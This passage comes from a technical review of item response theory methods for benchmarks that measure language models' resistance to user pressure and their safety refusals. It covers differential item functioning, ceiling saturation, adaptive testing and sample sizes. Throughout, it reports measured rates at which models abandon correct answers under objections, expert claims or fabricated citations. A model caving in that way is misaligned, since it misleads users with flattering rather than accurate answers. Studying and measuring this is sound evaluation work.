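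The second confound is the formatting instruction, such as "answer with the letter only". Moving it from the objection to the original question raised caving by 19.0 percentage points in Qwen2.5-3B but lowered it by 7.8 points in Qwen3-4B on the same 36 questions. The 26.8-point difference between these changes (p = 0.0059) is significant after correcting for the study's six main hypotheses, but not after correcting for all 41 comparisons.

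The instruction's wording also changed slightly when it was moved. In a free-form test, Gupta and colleagues moved a sentence without changing its wording. Caving fell by 5.1 points in Llama-3.1-8B, while an equivalence test indicated that any change in Qwen3-4B was smaller than 4.5 points. The difference between the models was only 6.1 points on shared questions and barely significant.

The multiple-choice result has the form of DIF. The questions and fabricated arguments stay the same, so under the Rasch model, moving the instruction should shift both models' log odds of holding by the same amount. But the shifts have opposite signs, so no single pair of difficulties, one for each position of the instruction, can describe both models.

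But two models are too few to establish a family effect, and Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B both belong to the Qwen family. They also differ greatly in resistance: with no formatting instruction, Qwen2.5-3B caved 43.3% of the time and Qwen3-4B 5.0%. If the version with the instruction in the question discriminates more sharply, a less resistant model could do worse on it and a more resistant model better without any DIF. To separate these explanations, a study would need several models from each family at similar levels of resistance.

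### Family effects on capability benchmarks

Zheng and Yang had enough open models to look for family effects directly, with responses from 1,823 to 5,000 models on each of five capability benchmarks. They identified the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families by name. To avoid choosing items and scoring models with the same data, they split the accounts that had uploaded the models into two halves. In one half, they estimated each item's DIF after adjusting for differences in ability, with three rounds of purification. They kept the 50% of items with the least DIF, weighted them to preserve the benchmark's mix of topics and difficulty, and used them to score models from the other half of the accounts. They then swapped the halves and repeated the procedure.

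They also drew 1,000 random subsets with the same size and mix, since any shorter test will reorder some models. Near-ties here are pairs of models from different families and accounts whose full scores are within one percentage point:

| | Rank correlation with full benchmark | Near-ties reversed, low-DIF items | Near-ties reversed, random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.924 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
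| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.915 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 0.930 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 0.948 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 0.900 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On WinoGrande, random items reversed the order of about as many nearly tied model pairs as low-DIF items did, but on the other four benchmarks they reversed far fewer. Some pairs with wider gaps also changed order. Among MMLU-Pro pairs up to five points apart, the low-DIF items reversed 23.6% and random items reversed 4.5%. The reversals don't show which order is right, and Zheng and Yang don't present the low-DIF items as a better test.

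Differences between families don't explain all of the extra reversals. On those four benchmarks, near-ties within a family also reversed about ten points more often than on random items, and comparing across families added another 6.7–18.0 points. When Zheng and Yang adjusted for ability with a different statistical model, the excess on these benchmarks fell from 16.9–28.6 points to 7.5–23.1 points, so the size of the effect is less certain than its existence.

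The flagged items partly overlapped between the two halves of the accounts. Of the fifth of items with the most DIF in one half, 31.5% to 38.5% were also in the top fifth in the other, compared with the 20% expected by chance. This may mainly show that a base model's quirks survive fine-tuning, because different accounts often fine-tune the same base model. No family benefited consistently across the benchmarks.

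### What counts as a group

Researchers who test people can usually record the groups of interest, such as sex or first language, in advance, but it is less obvious which grouping matters for language models.

Developer is the most natural way to group models, but few developers have released enough of them. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) tested for DIF on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had at least eight models in the data. OpenAI had 21 and Anthropic had 11, far below the 200 per group that Scott and colleagues recommend. The study used the Mantel-Haenszel test with three bands, so each band had on average fewer than four Anthropic models. Successive versions from one developer also tend to share data and training methods, so 11 models from three main training runs would be closer to three independent observations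 than to 11.

Grouping models by safety training would reveal more about pressure, since that training is a likely cause of differential item functioning (DIF). Developers rarely publish enough detail to group models this way, but researchers can compare open models before and after a given stage of training.

Reasoning mode is easier to study because researchers can switch it on and off in the same model. In the 13-tactic experiment, maximum reasoning had a large effect on GPT-5.6 Luna for hard logic puzzles but a tiny one for personal choices, which looks like DIF between modes.

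The groups can also be language versions of a benchmark, all answered by the same models. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave about 100 models translated versions of two benchmarks. They fitted a Rasch model to each version, aligned it with English, and tested whether each remaining item was harder or easier than the language's overall difficulty would predict. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, they flagged an average of 48.3% of the tested items per language, with a range of 34% to 63%. On Global MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, the average was 31.8%, with a maximum of 69% for Swahili.

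Those percentages exclude the anchors, which were the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least across languages. If none of the anchors had DIF, the shares of all items would be about 36% and 24%. Choosing anchors for their stability is also circular, as purification is. Still, the flagged shares are far above the 5% false discovery rate that Dhar and colleagues allowed, so translated versions of a pressure prompt can't be assumed to be safe anchors.

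The effect of a prompt's language can depend on the model's developer. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* tested models on harmful requests in ten languages. GPT models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese, while Grok failed 22.0% of the time in English and only 12.3% in Bengali. The study covers 61 model configurations but only 16 base models, and many configurations are the same model at different sampling settings. All 16 Grok configurations failed most often in English, but this is much weaker evidence than the same result from 16 separately trained models.

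Two models from different families may also differ for reasons unrelated to family. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions* analyzes 1,348 models on BIG-Bench Hard, where two models with 70 billion parameters differ by only seven correct answers out of 5,761.

*Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) shows that the order of some models reverses between a task on adjective order and one on logical deduction. Before attributing such a reversal to model family, a researcher should check that the family's members share the pattern and that it is larger than the ordinary variation among individual models.

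### DIF or a second trait

An item with DIF isn't necessarily bad, because it may depend mainly on a second trait that can differ between models with the same overall score.

When Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on a single HarmBench refusal score, they flagged a handful of items for differential item functioning (DIF). Most of the flags disappeared when they matched the models separately on direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text. Their dimensionality tests also supported several traits rather than one.

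This doesn't prove that the developers' models respond alike. If one developer had trained its models especially hard to refuse copyright requests, and we matched models on a copyright score, we would count the resulting difference as a real difference on a copyright trait instead of as DIF. Stewart and colleagues therefore don't rule out differences between developers within particular domains. Whether to call such a difference DIF depends on what the score is supposed to measure.

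Educational testing has the same difficulty. Maeda and Lu trained a language model to predict DIF from the text of about 42,000 school test questions, then identified the words behind its predictions. Many of those words reflected minor topics the test was designed to cover, rather than irrelevant content that should be removed. The predictions explained 4% to 32% of the variance in DIF, depending on the groups compared.

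Explanations may be even harder to find for language models. Zheng and Yang paired 250 items that had high DIF in both halves of their data with similar items that didn't. They then had two language models label the content of each item without being told which items had high DIF. None of the ten features they tested, such as whether an item involved space or time, reliably distinguished the two sets. The labels were broad and no human experts checked them, so a narrower feature could still be responsible.

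### Dropping, splitting or modelling flagged items

Researchers can reasonably drop a flagged item if the cause is unrelated to resistance, such as a mistranslated prompt, a judge that misreads one family's writing style, or a formatting instruction that affects some models more than others. Repairing the item is better if they can run it again.

Dropping an item that shows DIF can hide a real weakness if the families differ in how they respond to the pressure it applies. Suppose a benchmark has 80 ordinary objections and 20 fabricated citations. Two families each hold their position on 75% of the ordinary objections, but the first holds on 60% of the citations and the second on only 30%. Their overall hold rates are 72% and 66%. A DIF test would probably flag the citation items, and without them both families would score 75%. The second family's models would still be much easier to mislead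 with a false citation.

Splitting keeps the item but gives it separate parameters in each family, as if it were two different items. Replies to it still help compare models within a family, but no longer help compare the families. In the example, the citations would be about 1.3 logits harder for the second family, and both families would still get the same resistance estimate. The second family's weakness would appear only in the item parameters, which few leaderboard readers would check.

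The third option is to keep all the items and estimate the DIF as part of the model. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* does this for languages:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a[(θ + s) − (b + l + t)]

Here P is the chance of a safe reply, s is how much a model's safety changes in a given language, b is the prompt's difficulty in English, l is the language's overall effect, and t is the extra difficulty of that prompt in that language, which is the DIF. The 40 prompts that varied least serve as anchors, and the statistical model shrinks their t values strongly towards zero without fixing them there. For the other prompts, it shrinks most t values towards zero but lets a few stay large. Native speakers who checked extreme cases found some severe mistranslations, which are faults in the benchmark, but also accurately translated prompts whose concepts were specific to a culture.

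For a pressure benchmark, t could instead be the extra difficulty of a tactic for a model family. A report could then give each family's general resistance next to its weakness to fabricated citations. If many similar tactics have large t values for the same families, a second trait describes the pattern more simply than a long list of exceptions. With only a few models per family, the estimates of t would be very uncertain, and the shrinkage could hide a real weakness. Researchers should also publish the raw hold rates for each tactic and family, and show how the ranking changes with and without the flagged items.

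## Benchmark saturation and the precision of scores near the ceiling

A benchmark is saturated when nearly all models get nearly the same top score. An item can't separate two language models that always hold their position on it, even if it works the same way for every model family. Item response theory can measure how much precision remains at that point, but it can't add more.

### Information and standard error

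An item's information is the precision it adds to the estimate of a model's resistance. It equals the squared slope of the item's response curve divided by the variance of a single reply. Under the 2PL model the slope is aP(1 − P) and the variance is P(1 − P), where P is the chance of holding, so:

information = a²P(1 − P)

standard error = 1 / √(total information of all items)

Information peaks at a²/4 when the model holds half the time, and it approaches zero when the model nearly always holds or nearly always yields. These are the values for 100 items with a = 1, all equally difficult:

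| Chance of holding | Total information | Standard error of resistance | Standard error of the hold rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 0.2 logits | 5 points |
| 90% | 9 | 0.33 logits | 3 points |
| 99% | 0.99 | 1.0 logits | 1 point |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 3.2 logits | 0.3 points |

The last column shows why a saturated benchmark can look precise. The hold rate varies less near the ceiling, but each percentage point represents a much larger difference in resistance. An increase from 98% to 99% is 0.7 logits, compared with 0.04 for an increase from 50% to 51%. The bottom row understates the uncertainty, because a model that holds 99.9% of the time will usually hold on all 100 items, and the data alone then give no finite estimate of its resistance.

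High discrimination doesn't help much at the ceiling. An item with a = 2 provides four times as much information as one with a = 1 when a model's resistance equals the items' difficulty. It provides less than a quarter as much as the a = 1 item when resistance is three logits above that difficulty, because its curve has flattened by then.

An item that every model passes does not help distinguish them, and its estimated difficulty would fall towards minus infinity, so researchers usually drop such items before fitting. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues cut 5,255 items to 5,067 by removing those that lacked usable replies or had no variation. Dropping items can make a benchmark look less saturated without improving it. If every model passes 600 of 1,000 items, scores of 98% and 99% become 95% and 97.5% on the other 400, but the two models still fail 20 and 10 items.

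### What a five-unit spread rests on

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva et al., 2026) reports that a 2PL model still separates language models whose raw scores bunch together. The 2PL model was fitted to six safety benchmarks, with 29 to 82 language models on each. On Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 human-written adversarial dialogues, 67 of 77 models gave safe replies more than 95% of the time, but their estimated θ ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. The θ estimates were also widely spread among the 19 models that scored between 95% and 100% on HarmBench. On three of the benchmarks, no model scored above 95%.

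On Anthropic Red Team, Spagliardi and colleagues compare two models that score 0.957 and 0.999 and differ by nearly five units of θ. On 1,000 items, those scores mean 43 unsafe replies and one. That difference is real, but it is less impressive than the spread in θ and already visible in the counts. Converting the scores to log odds gives 3.1 and 6.9, which is already a gap of 3.8. The fitted θ also ranks models almost exactly as the raw score does, with a rank correlation of at least 0.97 on every benchmark. Most of the added resolution therefore seems to come from stretching the top of the scale.

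The logit scale magnifies differences between scores near the ceiling, but it also magnifies the noise in them. A second unsafe reply would lower a model's log odds of a safe reply by 0.69, while a 44th would lower them by only 0.02. Models with one and five unsafe replies would be 1.6 logits apart. If those six replies were to six different items, two equally safe models would show a split at least that uneven 22% of the time.

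The estimates also depend on a prior, in this case the starting assumption that θ follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The prior pulls extreme estimates towards 0 and gives a finite value to a model with a perfect score. The published estimate is the value that satisfies:

θ = Σ a(x − P)

Here x is 1 for a safe reply and 0 for an unsafe one, and the sum runs over all items. The estimate is a compromise between the replies and the prior, so at θ = 6.06, with discriminations near 1, the fitted curves must predict about six more unsafe replies than the model gave.

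The effect of the prior is easiest to see if all 1,000 items have a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. The estimates of θ would then be:

| Unsafe replies | No prior | Prior with standard deviation 2 | Prior with standard deviation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| 0 | infinite | 6.4 | 5.2 |

The prior barely affects the model with 43 unsafe replies but moves the model with one by 1.8 logits. It compresses the spread, so it can't explain why the published spread, 4.9 units, is wider than the gap between these two models in any column. The extra width must come from the estimated difficulties and discriminations, which are unreliable here. The 67 high-scoring models together gave fewer than 3,350 unsafe replies, or about three per item, so the fit has little data beyond the failures of the ten weakest models.

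A standard error would show how uncertain the top estimates are. Spagliardi and colleagues give a formula for it but no values for these models. Their formula adds the prior's precision to the items' information, so the standard error can never exceed 1, even for a model that has answered no items. In the simplified example, the model with one unsafe reply has a standard error of 0.38 with the prior and 1.0 without it.

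Repeating the test would probably change some of the few replies that decide the ranking near the ceiling. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected replies to the same items again, with the temperature set to zero both times, the typical model's scores changed on 2.8% of items on Do-Not-Answer, a benchmark of harmful requests, and on 25% of items on TruthfulQA, where a similarity threshold decides the score. A model near the ceiling has fewer borderline replies, so its scores would probably change less often. But 2.8% of 1,000 items is 28, so even a much lower rate could change the one score on which the top model's position depends.

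The 2PL model thus separates the safest models from those with dozens of unsafe replies, as the raw counts do, but it gives little reason to trust the order among the safest.

### Which pressure tests are near their ceiling

Published pressure tests range from nearly saturated to far from it. The last column below shows the standard error that 100 equally difficult items with discrimination a = 1 would give at each yield rate. If the items varied in difficulty, the standard error would be larger.

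| Test | Language model | Yield rate | Standard error from 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known facts, 13 kinds of pressure | eight models pooled | 1.3% | 0.88 |
| PARROT, claim by an expert | GPT-5 | 4% | 0.51 |
| SPINE, stereotypes, 15 turns | GPT-5.6 Terra | 12% | 0.31 |
| FIGS, ten turns | Grok 4.6 | 26.2% | 0.23 |
| FIGS, ten turns | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 0.21 |
| SPINE, factual errors, 15 turns | GPT-5.6 Terra | 53% | 0.20 |

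Pressure on well-known facts is nearly useless for comparing these models. A single expert claim is also becoming less useful for comparing strong models, and GPT-5 is no longer a recent one. PARROT compensates with its length, as its 1,302 questions reduce the standard error from 0.51 to about 0.14. Scores on the long conversations in SPINE and FIGS are well below the ceiling, even on factual questions.

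A test can also saturate at the bottom. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. The message "I think the answer is X", where X was a wrong option, swayed post-trained models (those trained further to turn a text predictor into an assistant) on 12% to 52% of the questions they could answer. When the message came after the model had answered, the range was 61% to 100%. An item on which a model always yields is as uninformative as one on which it never does, so a common scale for small and frontier models needs items of widely different difficulty.

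Developers' reports describe some results only in words. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6 on sycophancy. Sonnet 4.6 must therefore have scored below the test's ceiling, though Sonnet 5 may have reached it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model's results on user wellbeing, bias and integrity as broadly comparable to those of Opus 5, and a slight drop on election integrity as within the margin of error. Without the number of items and failures, a reader can't tell whether similar results mean that the models are equally good or that the test is saturated.

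A score of zero failures is also imprecise. The most compliant model in Li's test of performance targets against constraints had a violation rate of 0.0%. Even if that rate is based on all 80 scenario versions, it is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.7% at 95% confidence. This bound assumes that the scenarios resemble the situations of interest, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

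### Harder items and repeated sampling

Adding harder items is the most efficient way to improve precision near the ceiling. When items have equal discrimination, one item on which a model holds its position half the time provides as much information as about 25 items on which it does so 99% of the time. Pressure benchmarks can be made harder with, for example, longer conversations or false claims that take more work to check. The new items must be linked to the old scale, and the models used to calibrate them must include some that hold their position and others that yield.

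Items should also stay difficult as models improve. Harder reasoning problems may saturate again quickly, as the deep logic puzzles did at maximum reasoning. Items that put more pressure on a model to abandon answers it can already verify might stay difficult for longer.

If new items aren't available, researchers can sample more replies to the old ones. For a model that holds its position 99% of the time, sampling 25 replies to each of 100 items instead of one reduces the standard error from 1.0 to 0.2 percentage points. That takes 2,500 replies, compared with 100 replies to well-matched items. Sampling one reply to each of 2,500 different items would take the same number of replies and would also average out the peculiarities of individual items.

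Repetition averages out a judge's random errors but not its consistent ones. If a judge always misclassifies a certain correct reply as a concession, it will do so all 25 times. The repeated runs should also be close together in time. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one model served over an API scored differently on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items than it had two months earlier, apparently because the model behind the name had changed. Ordinary variation would have produced differences on about 2% of items.

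### Measuring how close a model came to yielding

A binary score gives the same 1 to a model that barely held and to one that was never in doubt. Yao and colleagues instead read the probabilities that a model assigns to the answer letters just before it answers. From these they calculate the lead of the model's own answer over the wrong answer that the user suggests:

lead = ln(probability of own answer) − ln(probability of suggested answer)

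The model's firmness on a question is the lead without any suggestion, and the push is the amount by which the suggestion reduces that lead. The suggested answer can win only if the push is at least as large as the firmness.

Two imaginary models show what the binary score leaves out:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right and suggested answer, before | 90% and 5% | 99% and 0.5% |
| Right and suggested answer, after | 60% and 30% | 95% and 4% |
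| Firmness | 2.9 | 5.3 |
| Push | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Remaining lead | 0.7 | 3.2 |
| Binary score | 1 | 1 |

The suggestion moved both models by about the same amount, but model A came much closer to yielding. If a model chose only between these two answers and sampled at a temperature of 1, the remaining lead would be its log odds of resisting the suggestion. The Rasch model estimates that quantity, θ − b, from many binary scores, but here a researcher can read it from a single forward pass.

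Yao and colleagues applied this to 13 model checkpoints from five lineages, using four sets of questions. Post-training multiplied the typical lead by two to twenty. Within each model, the lead was several times larger for firmly held answers than for loosely held ones, while the push differed by at most a factor of two or three. A low yield rate on a single-turn test was therefore mostly due to firmly held answers, not to a weaker response to the user.

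The push was also consistent between a lineage's base model and its released version. Ten comparisons between suggestions, such as whether a professor's claim moves a model more than an unreliable stranger's, came out the same way in both versions in 196 of 200 cases. But part of the push comes from merely mentioning an answer. The sentence "One of the listed options is X", which doesn't endorse X, had between half and all of the effect of the professor's claim. A pressure study would have to subtract this effect to measure deference.

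Measuring firmness can't replace testing models in conversation, because models often abandoned an answer after the user objected, even when it had a large lead on the bare question. Yao and colleagues divided the questions each model knew into fifths by firmness. When the user named a wrong answer in the second turn, all the post-trained versions of OLMo-2 switched to it on every question in the firmest fifth. Qwen2.5 Instruct switched on about a quarter of the questions in its firmest fifth and nearly all of those in its loosest. A researcher could instead measure the lead after the user objects, since that is the pressure that matters.

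The method requires access to a model's probabilities, which developers of closed models often don't provide, and a reply that begins with an answer letter. It doesn't cover models that reason before answering, which are the most likely to be near the ceiling. It would also require replacing the 2PL model with one for continuous responses.

### Choosing items for each model

Adaptive testing, used in computer-based exams, picks items to suit each test-taker. After every reply, the program re-estimates θ and chooses the unused item with the most information at that value, so a model that keeps holding its position gets harder items.

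Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, applied this to six capability benchmarks. They estimated the item parameters from 102 language models, then tested saved versions of six other models from different points in their pretraining. To measure saturation, they checked whether scores kept rising as training went on, using the rank correlation between the order of the versions and their scores:

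| | 10 items | 500 items |
|---|---|---|
| Random items, percentage correct | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Random items, estimated θ | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Adaptive items, estimated θ | 0.76 | 0.88 |

Nearly all the improvement came from choosing the items when the test had ten of them, but with 500 items most of it came from using θ instead of the percentage of correct answers. During the last 30% of one model's training, its percentage on HellaSwag fluctuated around the same level while the adaptive estimate kept rising.

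This is better evidence of restored resolution than a wide spread of estimates, because it compares the scores with something outside the test. Sycophancy research has no such external measure. More pretraining should make a model more capable, but further training can make a model more or less sycophantic depending on the benchmark, as happened with the three small open models.

Adaptive selection also avoids faulty questions, which usually discriminate poorly between stronger and weaker models. On MMLU, adaptively selected sets of 100 questions contained an average of 0.01 mislabelled questions, compared with 0.75 in random sets. This matters near the ceiling, where mislabelled questions and judge errors can account for much of the difference between two scores.

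For safety benchmarks the savings vary widely. Spagliardi and colleagues looked for the shortest adaptive test whose ranking of ten held-out models correlated at 0.90 or more with the ranking on the full benchmark:

| | Full length | Adaptive items needed | Correlation, adaptive | Correlation, same number of random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
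| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | more than 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

On HarmBench, adaptive item selection was no better than random selection, and on SafetyBench random selection did much better in the longer tests. On AIR-Bench, random selection caught up with adaptive selection at about 50 items. Spagliardi and colleagues explain that AIR-Bench has few highly discriminating items, so the adaptive method soon runs out of them.

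Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a similar pattern when they predicted full scores for held-out models. With about ten items, adaptive selection estimated scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than random selection, using 97% to 99% fewer items than the full benchmarks. At 25 items the advantage fell to 4% to 21%, and at 50 items random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. Adaptive selection kept its advantage longer when predicting a combined score over all eight. Random selection needed about 55 items to match 25 adaptive ones, and the two methods converged beyond 100 items.

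They also built a fixed 25-item test for each of their three traits. For refusal strictness, the fixed test had an error of 0.047, compared with 0.062 for randomly selected items. For truthfulness, the errors were 0.041 and 0.048, and for contextual harm the difference was negligible (0.065 and 0.067). Fixed tests are simpler to run and give every model the same items, but for the combined score, random selection became more accurate than a fixed test after about 50 items.

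These studies measure how well a short test reproduces the results of a long one. If the long test is saturated, the short one reproduces a ranking that is unreliable at the top. Adaptive testing can find the few items that are still informative and skip the rest, but it can't provide more information than the whole pool contains. It would be most useful for long pressure tests such as SPINE, where one item can take 25 turns, once there are full-test results from enough models to calibrate it.

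### What a linked scale can still measure

A linked scale can outlast the saturation of one of its benchmarks. Take the imaginary gentle and harsh benchmarks, with difficulties of −1 and 1, and give each 100 items with a discrimination of 1. The standard errors are:

| Resistance | Gentle benchmark | Harsh benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 3.3 | 1.2 |

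The gentle benchmark is nearly useless for measuring a model with a resistance of 4, but the harsh one still measures it reasonably well. Because the two benchmarks are linked to a common scale, researchers can compare that model with older ones tested only on the gentle benchmark, although any error in the link carries over into the comparison. A comparison between two new models that were both tested on the harsh benchmark doesn't depend on the link.

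The harsh benchmark has the same problem at a resistance of 6, and linking it to an easier benchmark can't help. Hofmann and colleagues describe another limit at the top of a scale. Items that none of the calibration models could solve all get effectively the same maximum difficulty, so the estimates don't show which of them are harder for a new, stronger model. Hofmann and colleagues recommend refitting the item parameters regularly with newer models. In a pressure benchmark, the equivalent items are those on which every calibration model yielded.

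When a model's resistance exceeds the difficulty of the hardest items, researchers can report a lower bound. A model that holds its position on all 100 harsh items has a resistance of at least about 4.5 logits, with 95% confidence. Two models with that result may be equally resistant or differ by several logits.

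## How many models and what kind of data the estimates need

The standard errors near the ceiling assume that each item's difficulty and discrimination are known. In practice, researchers estimate these values and the models' resistances from the same table of replies, and AI benchmarks, unlike school exams, have far more items than test-takers.

Under the Rasch model, one reply adds at most 0.25 units of information about the item and the same amount about the test-taker. The standard error of a difficulty is therefore at least 2/√(number of test-takers), and the standard error of a resistance is at least 2/√(number of items):

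| | Test-takers | Items | Difficulty, smallest standard error | Ability or resistance, smallest standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School exam | 3,000 | 40 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| AI benchmark | 12 | 5,000 | 0.58 | 0.03 |

A ranking of models can be accurate even when the item estimates are poor, because the errors largely average out over 5,000 items. Anchors, short tests and comparisons between tactics depend on the item estimates themselves, so they need more models.

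### Discriminations that grow without limit

With few models, the 2PL model can fail to give a finite estimate of an item's discrimination, a. Suppose ten models have resistances half a logit apart, from −2.25 to 2.25, and the five most resistant hold on an item while the other five yield. With b = 0, the two models nearest the boundary each have a 56% chance of replying as they did if a = 1, 92% if a = 10, and almost 100% if a = 100. Every increase in a improves the fit, so no finite value is best.

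Such splits often happen by luck. If an item's true discrimination is 1, it will split these ten models perfectly somewhere along the scale about 19% of the time. With 20 models over roughly the same range, this happens 1.3% of the time. A researcher who then selects the items with the highest estimated discrimination will mostly select ones that split the models by luck.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this effect on their safety benchmarks. They randomly split the models into two halves, fitted the 2PL model to each half, and selected the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half. Those items kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench in the second half.

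The remedy was a prior, which penalises implausible values. With a log-normal prior on discrimination, the fit maximises:

ln L − (ln a − m)² / (2s²)

L is the likelihood of the replies, and m and s are the centre and spread of plausible values of ln a. For a perfectly split item, ln L cannot rise above zero, while the penalty grows with a, so the estimate stays finite. With this prior and another on the item's intercept, the top items kept 68% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench. That is much better, but the remaining loss could be larger for a new developer's models, because the random halves contain models from the same families.

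### How many models are enough

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, studied the problem by simulation. They took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, generated artificial response tables under three common response models, and tried to recover the true values with four estimation tools. The tools were:

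- marginal maximum likelihood, which averages over an assumed distribution of ability
- Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many plausible sets of values
- variational inference, a faster approximation
- a neural network.

Over 18,000 simulation conditions, the classical tools were sometimes infeasible on large benchmarks. The tools that scale better could give unreliable item estimates and rankings when there were few models or their abilities were not normally distributed. Real sets of models often fall into clusters, such as small open models and frontier ones. If half the models have a resistance of −3 and half have 3, models in each group resist items with difficulties of −0.5 and 0.5 at rates only about five percentage points apart, so it is hard to tell from the replies which item is harder.

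The sample size needed for reliable estimates depends on the response model and on how widely the item difficulties are spread. Bulut cites Jiang and colleagues' finding that 30 test-takers are too few to estimate item parameters well. Yet in Bulut's own simulations, with 27 to 54 runs of coding agents, estimated difficulties correlated at 0.96 with the true ones. Bulut's response model had no discriminations to estimate, and the true difficulties were widely spread, with a standard deviation of 1.5 logits. With that spread, a standard error of about 0.4 logits would produce a correlation of about 0.96. If the standard deviation were only 0.5 logits, the same standard error would give a correlation of about 0.78. Pressure items that differ only in tactic may well be that close together.

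Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* that a much smaller sample, 12 language models, is enough for stable difficulty estimates. They chose models at intervals along a public ranking, from 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters, and collected up to 32 replies from each model to each item. They fitted a Rasch model, with a guessing term for multiple-choice questions, then refitted it with one language model removed at a time. On each of the 21 benchmarks tested this way, the new difficulties had an average correlation of at least 0.97 with the original ones, and the lowest single correlation was 0.91.

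But stability is not accuracy. Each refit shares 11 of its 12 models with the original. If an item's difficulty were an average of 12 random numbers, the averages with and without one of them would still correlate at √(11/12), or 0.96. Treating a difficulty as an average of 12 equally informative contributions gives a rough way to convert the leave-one-out correlation r into a reliability:

reliability = 1 − 11(1/r² − 1)

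The average r across the benchmarks was 0.993, which implies a reliability of about 0.84. On the weakest benchmark, a set of logic puzzles, r was 0.972, which implies a reliability of only 0.36. Difficulty estimates with these reliabilities would correlate at about 0.92 and 0.60 with estimates from unlimited similar models. So the 12 models were probably enough for most of the benchmarks, but not all. A leave-one-out check can't detect an error that affects every model, such as a wrong answer key.

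Twelve models were too few to fit anything more complex than a Rasch model. Equal discriminations gave the better BIC, which penalises extra parameters, on 21 of the 25 benchmarks that Sun and colleagues studied. On the other four, the 2PL fits showed warning signs, including 983 failed steps among 4,000 draws on one benchmark. Most fits with two or three traits did not converge.

The Rasch model also had the better BIC on seven of the eight safety benchmarks, but discriminations varied so widely that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues kept the 2PL model. These results are compatible because items do differ in discrimination, but finding out which discriminate best requires testing many language models. Most pressure studies test between five and 16, so they can support a Rasch model at best.

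More replies from the same models don't make up for having too few models. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) point out in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that repeated queries can reduce the noise in each model's result on an item, but don't add new test-takers. With 32 replies per item, a researcher can estimate how often a given model holds its position, but not how the next model will behave.

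To make better use of the available models, Takayama and Shimizu suggest a 2PL model that combines binary scores with the probability each model assigns to the correct answer, where its developer provides it. In their simulations, adding models with probabilities improved the item estimates more than adding models with binary scores. Adding noisy binary scores to an already precise set of probabilities could increase the error if every observation had equal weight.

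They also combined MMLU results from two public sources and found that ability shifted systematically between the two testing procedures. A pressure study that pools published results to get more models could have the same problem.

### A neural alternative

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, developed PSN-IRT, the neural estimator in the comparison by Jiang and colleagues. One network converts a language model's identity into an ability, and another converts an item's identity into four parameters. These are difficulty, discrimination, a guessing rate c and a "feasibility" d, the highest success rate that even a very able model can reach. A final layer combines them:

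P(success) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Training adjusts both networks to predict the ones and zeros. On data from 12 language models and 41,871 items, PSN-IRT predicted 80.0% of held-out replies correctly, compared with 72.1% for the best of four conventional estimators. But the conventional estimators also had to fit four parameters per item, which is hardest for them with so few models. Another neural method with a much simpler item structure reached 79.7%, so the extra parameters seem to have added little accuracy.

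Zhou and colleagues also ranked the 12 models separately on two halves of the test data. PSN-IRT produced the same ranking on both halves (a Kendall correlation of 1), while three of the conventional estimators had a correlation of 0.97. Twelve models form 66 pairs, so 0.97 means that only one pair was in a different order.

The item estimates were fairly stable when Zhou and colleagues trained on random subsets of the items, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.95 for difficulty and 0.74 to 0.82 for discrimination. That test varies the items but keeps the same 12 models. With each model scored one or zero on an item, only 4,096 patterns of scores are possible. Many of the 41,871 items must therefore share a pattern, and the replies give no basis for assigning those items different parameters, even when a neural network does the estimating.

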